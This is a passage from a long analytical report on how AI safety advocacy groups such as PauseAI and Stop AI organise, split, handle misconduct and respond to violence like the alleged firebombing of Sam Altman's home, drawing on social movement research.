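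The suggestion wouldn't have dealt with Elmore's own posts, because she doesn't treat them as private opinions. She has written that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, said she had repeatedly likened him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said he had asked both PauseAI organisations to object and both had refused. One reader of the exchange thought it was understandable that Elmore took literally a post Kasten says was a joke. Kasten replied that this ignored the comparisons with slavery. An employee of PauseAI US, writing before the email, agreed with Elmore that working for an AI company is morally wrong, but said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

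Commenters also argued at length about prosecutions. One said Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. The commenter worried that such talk would end useful cooperation, in which a safety researcher might write a paper that campaigners could show to politicians. Others replied that asking a court to judge people is the opposite of calling for violence, and that reckless endangerment is already a crime. Some of them still thought the Nuremberg comparison was a poor one, because it suggests punishing people under laws that didn't exist when they acted.

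Kasten accused PauseAI Global of playing down how closely the organisations had been linked at the start. He has a point here, because PauseAI Global was still presenting PauseAI US as part of the network in March 2026, even though PauseAI US had been legally separate for more than two years. Da Rui left the question for Fournes, who knew the history better.

PauseAI Global's motives are harder to judge. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund wouldn't pay for advocacy and had refused to support PauseAI for that reason, and suspected that fear of upsetting funders had led to the new rule about character. Another thought that if large funders were avoiding PauseAI because of PauseAI US, that was a serious reason to separate. Neither gave evidence, but if they are right, a few funders influenced the split without ordering it.

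### More volunteers than PauseAI could greet

The quarrel became public just as PauseAI was attracting more people than ever, though it was spreading only slowly to new countries. It had chapters in 13 countries in September 2025. Later that year, its newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reported 15 national groups, many of which began as conversations on PauseAI's Discord server. By October 2026, PauseAI covered 17 countries.

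PauseAI had just over 600 members in September 2025. A year later, 681 people signed up in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In 2025 PauseAI invited each new volunteer to a one-to-one call. Half-hour calls with all 681 people would take one full-time worker about nine weeks, and many of the volunteers would have lost interest by then.

Judging by the discussion of both, the resignation came within days of the email. Many of those newcomers therefore joined a movement whose leaders had just fallen out, and anyone in the United States had to find out which PauseAI to join. Alexander gave American readers three choices: ask PauseAI Global how soon it would expand into the country, join PauseAI US despite its faults, or try a smaller group called StopTheRace. He admitted this was "slightly complicated". New volunteers may not want to research a movement's internal disputes before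 joining it.

### Two organisations, one name

The separation gives each organisation more freedom. PauseAI US can confront companies headquartered in its own country without worrying whether a French chapter will have to explain the US group's language to a minister. PauseAI Global can approach company researchers as possible allies. One commenter thought the two might work well as good cop and bad cop. But that requires listeners to tell them apart, and a senator's assistant who gets letters from two organisations called PauseAI probably won't.

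PauseAI US and PauseAI Global already duplicated some work before they split. PauseAI US recruits leaders for its local groups and offers a structured summer internship, while PauseAI Global has its own system for welcoming volunteers and supporting chapters. If PauseAI Global now sets up American groups, the two organisations could compete for organisers in the same city and ask the same member of Congress for separate meetings. Otherwise, PauseAI Global will have no endorsed chapter in the United States.

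Renaming PauseAI Global would remove much of the confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it had legitimate reasons to break away but didn't endorse everything in the email, said that in its place he would probably change his own organisation's name to get free. Another commenter worried that this would reward behaviour that PauseAI Global considers bad, but accepted that an organisation can control only its own name. Every PauseAI Global chapter would lose the name recognition that now brings people to it. That loss would grow with each new recruit, so if PauseAI Global is ever going to rename itself, it should do so soon.

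PauseAI Global might instead try to make PauseAI US give up the name, but it might not win. In the United States, rights to a name come largely from using it there, and PauseAI US has done so for years. One commenter proposed that a funder pay Elmore to start an organisation with a more combative name and leave "PauseAI US" to the global body. Under the proposal, she would also agree to be a little more careful about criticising people. That condition might prevent a deal by reopening the argument about tone that the new name was supposed to settle, so a funder would do better to pay for the change of name alone.

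Groups can avoid these problems by cooperating without sharing a name. At the London march in February 2026, Fournes told a crowd that included Pull the Plug's supporters, "We do not agree on everything," Transformer reported. If the two groups fall out, either can decline the next march without having to write to its own volunteers to disown the other's leaders.

Humans First also planned to split in April 2026. The details come from The Dossier, a publication hostile to the group, which quoted its announcement. Humans First had tried to unite conservatives and progressives who wanted AI regulated. It now intended to work only with conservative activists, under the Republican organiser Amy Kremer, while its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". The Dossier took this as proof that the group had always been a front, but the quoted passages don't show that. Organisers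 might split simply because they find that one message can't reach both audiences. The progressive staff would have to build a reputation from nothing, but nobody would expect them to answer for what Kremer said.

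## Misconduct and violence when no one is in charge

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US fell out over tone, but both told their volunteers to obey the law. When someone in a network steals, harasses people or threatens to kill them, the other groups have to act quickly, often without knowing which of them should. Nobody in a loose association has to answer for members' conduct the way a chief executive answers for a company's staff, and nobody is responsible for assigning that duty.

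Many outsiders blamed the whole effective altruism (EA) movement, though no one was in charge of it, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that several EA leaders had heard complaints about him years earlier. Any of them could decline to work with him, but none had the job of collecting the complaints or warning people who were about to take his money.

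### Short of expulsion

Nobody can expel a person from the AI safety movement, but groups can make it harder for that person to do harm in its name. They can ban the person from their events and forums, refuse funding, warn other groups, publish rules that the person has clearly broken, and announce that the person doesn't speak for them.

Each measure works on only some people. Losing a grant matters a great deal to a paid organiser but not to a volunteer who needs no funding. Losing a job may not matter for long either. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and parted with him after learning he had once said that the proper reaction to AI risk was to burn down AI labs. By November he had launched his own organisation, according to Transformer.

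Excluding someone can also separate them from the people who were holding them back. When Holly Elmore made Stop AI's founders leave PauseAI, she protected its reputation for obeying the law, but the founders then ran a group in which nobody could forbid them to break it. She was probably right to exclude them, since PauseAI could hardly have kept members who wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. But a group that excludes someone because their behavior is worrying should consider who will stay in contact with them.

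Written rules let a group act before anyone commits a crime. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, marchers pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report threatening behaviour. An organiser can send someone home for breaking that pledge without having to show that the person is dangerous. PauseAI US also checks placards and rejects any that could suggest violence, even by showing blood.

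### The community health team

Effective altruism has a central service for complaints, CEA's community health team. Anyone can report another person's conduct to the team, which can speak to the person accused, keep them out of CEA's conferences, and advise organisers and funders who ask about them. The team also does preventive work. The posts collected under EA Forum's *CEA Community Health and Special Projects Team* include advice on one-to-one meetings at conferences and a reminder not to trust people more just because they are involved in EA.

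A central service can notice a pattern that local groups would miss. If a man behaves badly in Boston, Berlin and then at a conference in London, each organiser sees a single incident that might have been a misunderstanding. A team that hears all three complaints has much better reason to act. But the team can't compel witnesses to talk or make an independent group follow its advice. CEA says it doesn't have or want control over the community.

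Critics have objected to the team's position as well as its decisions, because it works for one of the movement's central organisations and may have to judge people who have power over its own employer. In February 2023 a trustee of Effective Ventures, which then housed CEA, resigned over a complaint of misconduct that the team had known about since 2021. The team also keeps reports confidential to protect the people who make them, so an accused person may not know enough to reply, and outsiders can't tell whether the team was too lenient or too harsh. After FTX, some people asked why the team hadn't given a warning. A small team that deals mainly with personal conduct was unlikely to uncover fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, although its name may have led people to think that someone was looking for it.

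CEA has since become larger and more powerful. Its staff grew from 42 to 66 in 2025, and it merged with EA Funds, which makes grants, according to *Building sustainable momentum*. In 2026 it moved decisions on grants for professional city and national groups to EA Funds, according to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*. The team that previously made those decisions had also supported the groups' leaders, who may now find it easier to admit a problem to that team. But one charity now receives complaints, runs the main conferences and the EA Forum, and distributes more of the money. If those parts of CEA act on the same complaint, an organiser could lose her platform and her income together. That makes the sanction stronger and a mistaken one more damaging, so there is a good case for letting people appeal to someone outside CEA.

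*My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* argues that CEA's rising attendance figures don't measure the health of EA as a community and an intellectual project, and that this health is failing.

### Reputation as a common pasture

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals without an owner or a government to manage them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared such resources for centuries without ruining them, although economists had expected each user to take too much. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow, five of which suit a network of AI safety groups.

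| Principle | How villagers and farmers applied it | What AI safety groups could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | In the Swiss village of Törbel, only citizens could graze cows on the common pasture | Publish a list of chapters and of people who may speak for them |
| Monitoring | The Törbel official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine | Give a named person the job of reading reports and checking chat servers |
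| Graduated sanctions | A first offender often paid very little, and repeat offenders paid more | Start with a conversation and go on to warnings, suspension and a ban |
| Cheap dispute settlement | Farmers around Valencia take quarrels over water to a court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral | Ask organisers from uninvolved groups to decide within days |
| Nested bodies | Farmers on one canal manage it themselves and join larger bodies to manage the river | Let local groups handle rudeness, and pass threats and serious misconduct upward |

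A good reputation is like a pasture because every group benefits from it, none can easily be kept from using it, and any of them can damage it. PauseAI already applies several of the principles. Its *Code of Conduct* lists seven responses to bad behaviour, from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* requires moderators to pass concerns to a designated contact, who keeps a confidential record. Its *Sexual Harassment Policy* commits PauseAI to following up a report within three working days. The protocol also requires an independent route for complaints about the contact or senior leaders, but it lists the outside adviser's name as "to be confirmed". Naming an adviser would take little effort, and organisations are most tempted to mishandle complaints about their own leaders.

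The comparison with a pasture fails in three important ways. Villagers decide who may graze, but a movement can't control whom outsiders count as part of it, and they may count a stranger who once posted on its chat server. One extra cow does little harm, so a small first fine makes sense, but a single firebomb can damage a movement's reputation more than years of rudeness, and no group should respond to a credible threat with an informal reminder. Some people who can damage a movement's reputation also get nothing from it. For example, the Stop AI protester who insulted an EA conference audience had no reason to protect EA's reputation.

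A movement can protect its reputation, at least for a while, by hiding misconduct. A group that treats reputation as a shared resource to conserve may therefore press victims to keep quiet. It would do better to judge itself by whether people are safe and whether complaints get an honest hearing, even when that brings bad publicity.

### Stop AI and its missing founder

Stop AI committed itself to nonviolence from the start but broke the law on purpose. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. That November, the group reported one of its two founders, Sam Kirchner, to the police.

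Stop AI says in a public statement that Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused him access to the group's money. The group says he renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Stop AI kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. Members who met him later on the day of the alleged assault say he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done, and that they didn't then consider him an immediate threat. They last had contact with him on the evening of 20 November, and the next morning they found his home unlocked and empty.

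Just before 11 that morning, San Francisco police got a call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the company told staff to stay inside and to remove their badges when leaving. On a recording of police radio, someone alleged that the man might have bought weapons. Stop AI warned the security teams of the large AI companies and then published its statement, which said it knew of no specific threat. In *You can't trust violence*, a campaigner unconnected with the group reports having also phoned the companies to warn them.

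There is no public evidence that Kirchner attacked anyone at an AI company. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a forum post, quotes the magazine's judgement that his true intentions are impossible to know. Fortune reported that he was still missing in mid-April 2026. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, also says that nobody knows where he is. It quotes a friend who recalled Kirchner saying it was too late for nonviolence.

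Stop AI did the most important things right by putting strangers' safety ahead of loyalty to a founder, Kirchner, and naming him publicly. But his own colleagues had to judge how dangerous he was within days of a fight, apparently without help from anyone trained in threat assessment. Their statement ended by telling Kirchner he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, followed by the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One EA Forum commenter found the slogan badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety, and said Kirchner had to stop working on AI issues for good. The message to a missing friend may have been worth including, but the slogan didn't belong in a public warning.

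The group announced in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the previous year, and five people now lead it together. It still uses civil disobedience. In August 2026 its organiser Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors, and International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

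Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it and then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. They say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

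The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him. At a hearing on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now getting treatment.

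Reporters soon found his posts on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined about two years earlier and written 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had marked one as ambiguous and given him a warning. He had no role in PauseAI and had never attended an event. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

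Other people had seen other signs, but nobody seems to have connected them before the attack. Stop AI says that he joined its forum months earlier, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told firmly that it would. KRDO reported that in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive.

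Sharing warnings might have helped, though less than it seems in hindsight. Suppose 10,000 people all use the same two chat servers, and one of them will turn violent. Moderators on each server flag a dangerous person 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 1 per cent of the time. Each server will flag about 100 harmless people, so someone flagged on one server has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the dangerous person. If the two servers make independent mistakes, someone flagged on both has about a 45 per cent chance of being that person. But the mistakes would overlap, because a person who makes dark jokes on one server probably makes them on the other, so the actual figure would be far lower.

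Given these numbers, it makes sense to talk privately with someone after a first warning sign, and to let the designated contacts of different groups compare serious concerns. There is a strong case against a shared blacklist, because almost everyone on it would be harmless. A conversation might also have led a young man in a mental health crisis to a doctor.

PauseAI announced no new rules in its statement. It already had a code of conduct before the attack, and its safeguarding protocol is undated, so there is no sign that either was a response. Moderators could easily save a copy of a banned user's messages before removing them, which would preserve evidence and avoid the impression that the group had something to hide.

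### Who gets the blame

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

The more careful version of this charge is that campaigners' rhetoric can lead to violence even if they don't call for it. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made this argument after the OpenAI lockdown, urging people to examine how fear of technology turns into threats against its developers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Fortune that apocalyptic language can radicalise young and anxious followers who are looking for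 a purpose.

PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. A co-leader of Stop AI said much the same. Both groups have an interest in believing this, and the April case does little to support it, since the accused man had found both groups' forums but joined neither group's campaigns. The case doesn't refute the argument either, because police reports don't record the angry people whom a march or a letter to a senator has calmed, and nobody knows how many there are.

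*You can't trust violence* offers the further defence that people seldom hold other political movements responsible for isolated attackers. Its author suspects that movements usually turn violent when governments repress them, but admits that the bombing of abortion clinics is an exception. That exception is uncomfortably similar to the case of AI, because the bombers believed they were preventing mass killing. Campaigners who think AI may kill everyone can keep saying so, but they have more reason than most to repeat that violence would be wrong and would fail.

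### Disruption, violence and the radical flank

Activists and their critics often use "extreme" for actions that have little in common. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, sat outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days taking only vitamins and electrolytes. A hunger strike risks only the striker's health. Locking a company's doors disrupts other people's work, breaks the law and may block their way out, but it isn't an attack on them. Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, and so does *You can't trust violence*, partly because fires and fights over property can easily hurt people.

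A shared reputation also differs from a shared pasture because an extreme group may make a moderate one look better, while overgrazing never improves a neighbour's grass. Sociologists call any change that an extreme group causes in support for moderates, good or bad, a radical flank effect.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was the same in every version, and another group in its movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands didn't have this effect. Participants apparently saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, so they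 identified with it more.

The extreme group itself usually loses support. In six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, people gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, and in most of the experiments these tactics also reduced support for the cause.

A similar effect appeared outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, had risen from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The rise was small, and the study is weaker evidence than an experiment because it had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protests.

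Street violence has had the opposite effect. In 2016 riots broke out in Barcelona while researchers happened to be surveying people about the 15-M movement, which had occupied Spanish squares in 2011 to protest austerity. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after the riots began, and found support for the movement about 12 percentage points lower among those interviewed after.

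One plausible explanation is that the experiments presented two separate groups, while people in Barcelona saw one movement. If an extreme act made people who can tell two groups apart 3 points more likely to support the moderate one, and everyone else 12 points less likely, the moderate group would lose support overall once more than one person in five confused the two. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, overlapping histories and protests outside the same offices, so more than one person in five could easily confuse them.

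Other differences make the results hard to apply to AI. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, whereas many people first heard of PauseAI in reports about a firebombing. The surveys measured public opinion, but AI campaigners also need legislators to meet them and company researchers to talk to them, and either group may be quicker to withdraw than the public. A study of property damage is also weak evidence about the effects of an alleged attempt to kill someone. Research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which Stop AI's members liked to cite, found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, but it covered campaigns to win independence or overthrow governments, which differ greatly from a campaign for a treaty or a law.

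Any benefit to PauseAI from Stop AI's disruption depends on PauseAI having no part in it, so moderate groups can't safely encourage such disruption. If PauseAI quietly encouraged Stop AI to lock OpenAI's doors and a journalist found out, the two groups would no longer look separate, and PauseAI would share the blame.

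## What earlier movements show about loose and tight organisation

Unions, civil rights groups and climate campaigns have tried most of the arrangements that AI safety groups are choosing between. Some lasted long enough for researchers to compare the results, though they disagree about how much a movement's success depends on its organisation.

### Fifty-three American challengers

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known comparison in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample from hundreds of groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and ended up with 53. Random sampling avoids much of the bias of choosing cases from memory, which would produce mostly famous movements, many of which are famous because they won. A group still had to leave some trace in the historical record to be included.

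Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. It won new advantages if those people got benefits they had sought. Together the two measures give four outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

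In Gamson's terms, an AI campaign that is invited to summits but changes no policy has been co-opted. If Congress limited the training of large models without dealing with the campaigners who had asked for the limits, the campaigners would have been preempted. In Gamson's sample, 58 per cent of groups won acceptance, new advantages or both, and the other 42 per cent collapsed.

According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a university teaching text, he called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a list of members and at least three levels of internal division. He called it centralised if a single leor central committee dominated it. About seven in ten of the bureaucratic groups won acceptance, compared with fewer than three in ten of the others. Nearly two-thirds of the centralised groups won new advantages, about twice the rate among the rest. Of all the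 groups, 43 per cent formally split, and those groups were less likely to succeed. By these definitions PauseAI, with its charter and its global, national and local levels, would probably count as bureaucratic, while effective altruism as a whole would not.

Fifty-three groups is a small sample. If two-thirds of the groups in one half succeed and one-third in the other, the true gap in success rates could be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points, given the usual margin of error. Success or failure could also affect how a group is organised, rather than the other way round. A winning group attracts members and then needs a constitution and a membership list to manage them, and losing gives members more to quarrel about.

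Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, lists further objections, including that the 53 cases weren't independent, because one group's success could depend on another's, and that many were trade unions. A 1935 US law required employers to bargain with unions their workers had chosen, which helped many unions at once, whatever their internal structure.

### Timing and crisis

Jack Goldstone went further in his 1980 reanalysis, concluding that a group's organisation and tactics affected neither whether it succeeded nor when. He thought broad national crises gave challengers their opportunities. If he was right, the time a campaign spends perfecting its federation is mostly wasted.

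Gamson replied in the same journal, and other researchers joined in. They disagreed largely about method, including how to classify the groups and what to count as success. In 1992 Scott Frey and two colleagues reran the analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's corrections and one with their own. They found that groups were more likely to win new advantages if they weren't trying to remove their opponent from power and if they avoided splitting into factions.

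The reanalyses therefore support unity more than they support central control. An earlier reanalysis, by John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross, found that bureaucracy and centralisation helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* suggests a plausible reason for the acceptance, that opponents find it easier to talk to a group with an identifiable leader. Homer Steedly and John Foley ranked the number of a group's alliances second among the causes of success, ahead of the absence of factions. That is encouraging for coalitions like the one behind the San Francisco march, although a group that looks likely to win also finds allies more easily.

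Organisation could still matter in Goldstone's account if it keeps a group alive until a crisis comes. If challengers can win only during a crisis, and one occurs in one year out of ten on average, a group that lasts three years has a 27 per cent chance of seeing one, and a group that lasts fifteen has a 79 per cent chance. Daniel Cress and David Snow later studied 15 organisations of homeless people in American cities. All five that succeeded had survived for at least a year, met regularly and kept up their campaigns. PauseAI's leaders similarly argue that a constituency has to exist before the crisis does.

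Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that building organisations could harm a movement. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977) they looked at the unemployed and industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. They argued that poor people won concessions by withdrawing cooperation that institutions needed, through strikes, sit-ins and refusing to pay rent. Leaders who turned to recruiting members had less time for disruption. They also needed money from elites, who gave it only to organisations that helped to calm unrest. The teaching text illustrates the loss of time with the writer's experience at a peace group, whose one paid worker spent most of his time raising money, mostly for his own salary.

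Other research suggests that different forms suit different stages. Informal groups are better at building solidarity and at disruptive protest, while organisations with regular staff find it easier to raise money from foundations and to defend what a movement has already won. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, Giugni (1998) considered Gamson's study perhaps the most systematic of its kind more than twenty years after it appeared, but thought researchers still knew too little about under what conditions movements produce particular effects.

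### Quarrels and schisms

Gamson counted only formal schisms, but a movement can argue constantly without splitting. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) complain that researchers have often treated infighting and schism as the same thing. They define infighting as the expression of dissent or debate among activists about the movement's past, present or future. It can lead to a schism, but it can also help a group work out what it stands for. Organisers of gay rights marches on Washington, for example, argued at length about whether to name bisexual and transgender people in the title. They needed to have this argument because the decision affected the marches' demands, speakers and fundraising.

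In the 1960s, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash thought that inclusive organisations, which ask little of members and let them belong to other groups, were "split-resistant". Exclusive organisations demand loyalty and a lot of time, so a member who disagrees has to submit or leave. Most AI safety clubs are inclusive by this standard, since a student can take the course, disagree with much of it and belong to other societies. A campaign with one demand and a code of conduct is closer to the exclusive type, which may be one reason the most bitter split so far was at PauseAI.

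Some splits do less damage than others. The National Organization for Women (NOW) survived two in its early years. Conservative members from Ohio left over abortion rights and later founded the Women's Equity Action League for women who wanted equality at work without a fight over abortion. Using a new name avoided confusion about which group opposed abortion. Members with ties to trade unions left when NOW endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overridden laws protecting working women.

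Doug McAdam found that factional disputes in the civil rights movement led to rival organisations and drained the energy needed for protest. Robert Benford found that disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement exhausted some groups and energised others. Because disputes can have either effect, an outsider can learn little about a movement's future by counting the arguments in its chat server. It is more useful to know whether members have an accepted way to end an argument.

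### Why some Sierra Club groups did better

Comparisons between movements, such as a miners' union and a suffrage society, mix the effects of structure with the effects of every other difference between them. Kenneth Andrews, Marshall Ganz, Matthew Baggetta, Hahrie Han and Chaeyoon Lim avoided much of this problem by comparing groups within one federation, the Sierra Club. This American environmental organisation, founded in 1892, had about 750,000 members at the time of their study. Its roughly 400 state chapters and local groups shared a name, a national office and a set of rules, but some achieved far more than others.

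The five researchers surveyed the groups and their volunteer leaders, and published the results as *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010). They judged each group by its public recognition, how many members took part and how well it developed new leaders. Money, members and a sympathetic local population helped, but the strongest results concerned what the leaders did. Groups were more effective when they had more committed activists, ran a busy programme, built their capacity to organise, and had leaders who shared the work as a team instead of each running a separate project.

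These are correlations, and much of the information came from the leaders themselves. An effective group also attracts committed people, so the survey can't show how much a struggling group would gain by copying its neighbour's habits. It does show that a federation can have very strong and very weak groups under identical rules, so a network that spends all its time on its constitution may be neglecting what varies most.

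Ganz had reached similar conclusions about the United Farm Workers, a union he had worked for before he became a sociologist. He thought leaders chose better strategies when they had to answer to their members and held regular, open meetings with the power to make decisions. Raising part of the budget from members helped keep leaders accountable. He preferred teams to single leaders, especially teams that mixed people from the constituency with outsiders who had campaigned elsewhere.

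AI safety clubs could easily act on this by sharing leadership among, say, four students in different years, so that only one or two leave at a time. A club that relies on one brilliant president is unlikely to survive her graduation. Ganz's advice about money is harder to follow because few clubs have members who pay for anything.

### The friends who run things

Many American feminists of the late 1960s distrusted leaders and formal rules, and met in small groups that had neither. Jo Freeman, who belonged to the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that no group is without structure. People who meet for any length of time develop habits about who speaks, who gets consulted and whose objections count. If a group chooses not to write these habits down, only the people who already know them can use them.

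The people in charge were usually friends who talked the issues over outside meetings and arrived with much the same opinion. Freeman called them an elite, though not conspirators, because they had power over a larger group without being responsible to it, often without its knowledge. They couldn't be removed because nobody had appointed them. Newcomers outside the right friendship circle might work hard for months without learning how the group made its decisions.

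She described a similar problem with the press. Journalists want someone to quote, so they pick spokespeople themselves if a movement doesn't. Other activists resent the women who become famous this way, but cannot instruct them. The women are attacked by their own side and may leave the movement, then keep speaking to the press with even less reason to consult anyone in it.

Freeman didn't want every circle of friends to adopt a constitution. She thought an unstructured group could work well if it was small, had a specific task, communicated constantly and didn't depend on specialists. For larger groups she proposed seven principles:

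- The group gives specific people specific jobs by a democratic procedure.
- Those people answer to the group for what they do.
- It spreads authority among as many people as is reasonable.
- It rotates jobs, though slowly enough for people to learn them.
- It assigns work by ability and interest, and trains people who lack the skills.
- Everyone gets information as widely and as often as possible.
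- Everyone has equal access to the group's resources, such as a printing press or someone's expertise.

A few of Freeman's principles apply directly to AI safety groups. An organiser can publish who decides on the budget and when that person's term ends. The resource that one member controls, like the printing press in Freeman's example, might be the password to the mailing list or an introduction to the one grantmaker everybody relies on. EA's critics have long described something like Freeman's informal elite, where a few dozen people who know one another well have great influence over a movement that nobody officially runs.

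Cathy Levine answered Freeman in the essay *The Tyranny of Tyranny*. She denied that the movement needed to outgrow small groups of friends. In her view, large formal organisations copied the habits of the male-dominated left, wore people out and treated their personal lives as a distraction from politics. Women stayed in small groups because they trusted and supported one another there, and she wanted a movement made of many such groups.

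Levine was right that formal rules don't abolish cliques. Friends can elect one another, and a treasurer elected by six flatmates isn't much more accountable than one who simply took the job. Size also doesn't always explain why groups abandon shared decision-making. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, had grown dramatically in the year before its members turned against decision-making by the whole group, but some of the complaints arose in local projects with fewer than a dozen people. Levine's answer works best inside a small group, though. It gives fifty such groups no way to settle a disagreement with one another, or to find out who has been speaking to journalists in their name.

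### Quick to gather, slow to change course

Social media have made it much easier to assemble a crowd without an organisation. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who has spent years among protesters in several countries, argued that assembling so quickly leaves a movement less able to make decisions together. The organisers of the March on Washington in 1963 spent months arranging buses, toilets, loudspeakers and lunches. People who do such tedious work together learn whom to trust and how to reach a decision under pressure. A movement that fills a square within a week of the first post has not had that practice. Tufekci calls the result a tactical freeze, in which a movement repeats the tactic that first brought people together because it has no accepted way of choosing another.

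Her main example is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began as a protest against building over the park. Volunteers ran a library and a clinic there and skilfully coordinated supplies online. But when the government offered to talk, nobody had clear authority to negotiate for everyone in the park. People were still debating what to do when the police cleared it in mid-June. The park is still there, so the protest achieved its original aim, but the large movement that formed around it never agreed on a next step.

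The civil rights movement had to keep changing tactics because its opponents adapted. Bus boycotts worked in the mid-1950s, until the authorities learned to use the courts and harassment against them. Activity then slackened until students began sitting in at segregated lunch counters in 1960. In 1963, in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King and his colleagues couldn't find enough adults willing to go to jail, and argued about whether to let children march. While King was away giving a speech, the others let the children march. He accepted the decision, and the campaign succeeded. Adapting this way takes members who trust one another enough to change the plan in their leader's absence, so the group can be neither strictly controlled from the centre nor a crowd of strangers.

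The Hong Kong protests of 2019 are the best evidence against Tufekci's argument. Protesters without formal leaders discussed tactics in online forums and messaging channels, and moved from marches to an airport occupation to scattered neighbourhood actions too quickly for the police to keep up. They forced the government to withdraw the extradition bill that had provoked the protests. The national security law that Beijing imposed the following year defeated the movement, but not because the protesters had been slow to adapt.

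Tufekci adds that politicians learn to discount crowds that were easy to gather. The 1963 march impressed politicians in Washington partly because they knew how much organisation it required. The National Walkout to Freeze AI reached about 50 places within two months of its sponsor's launch, so a senator might reasonably wonder how many hosts would still be organising by spring. A second, different campaign by the same hosts would answer that question better than a repeat of the walkout.

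### Writing the rules in advance

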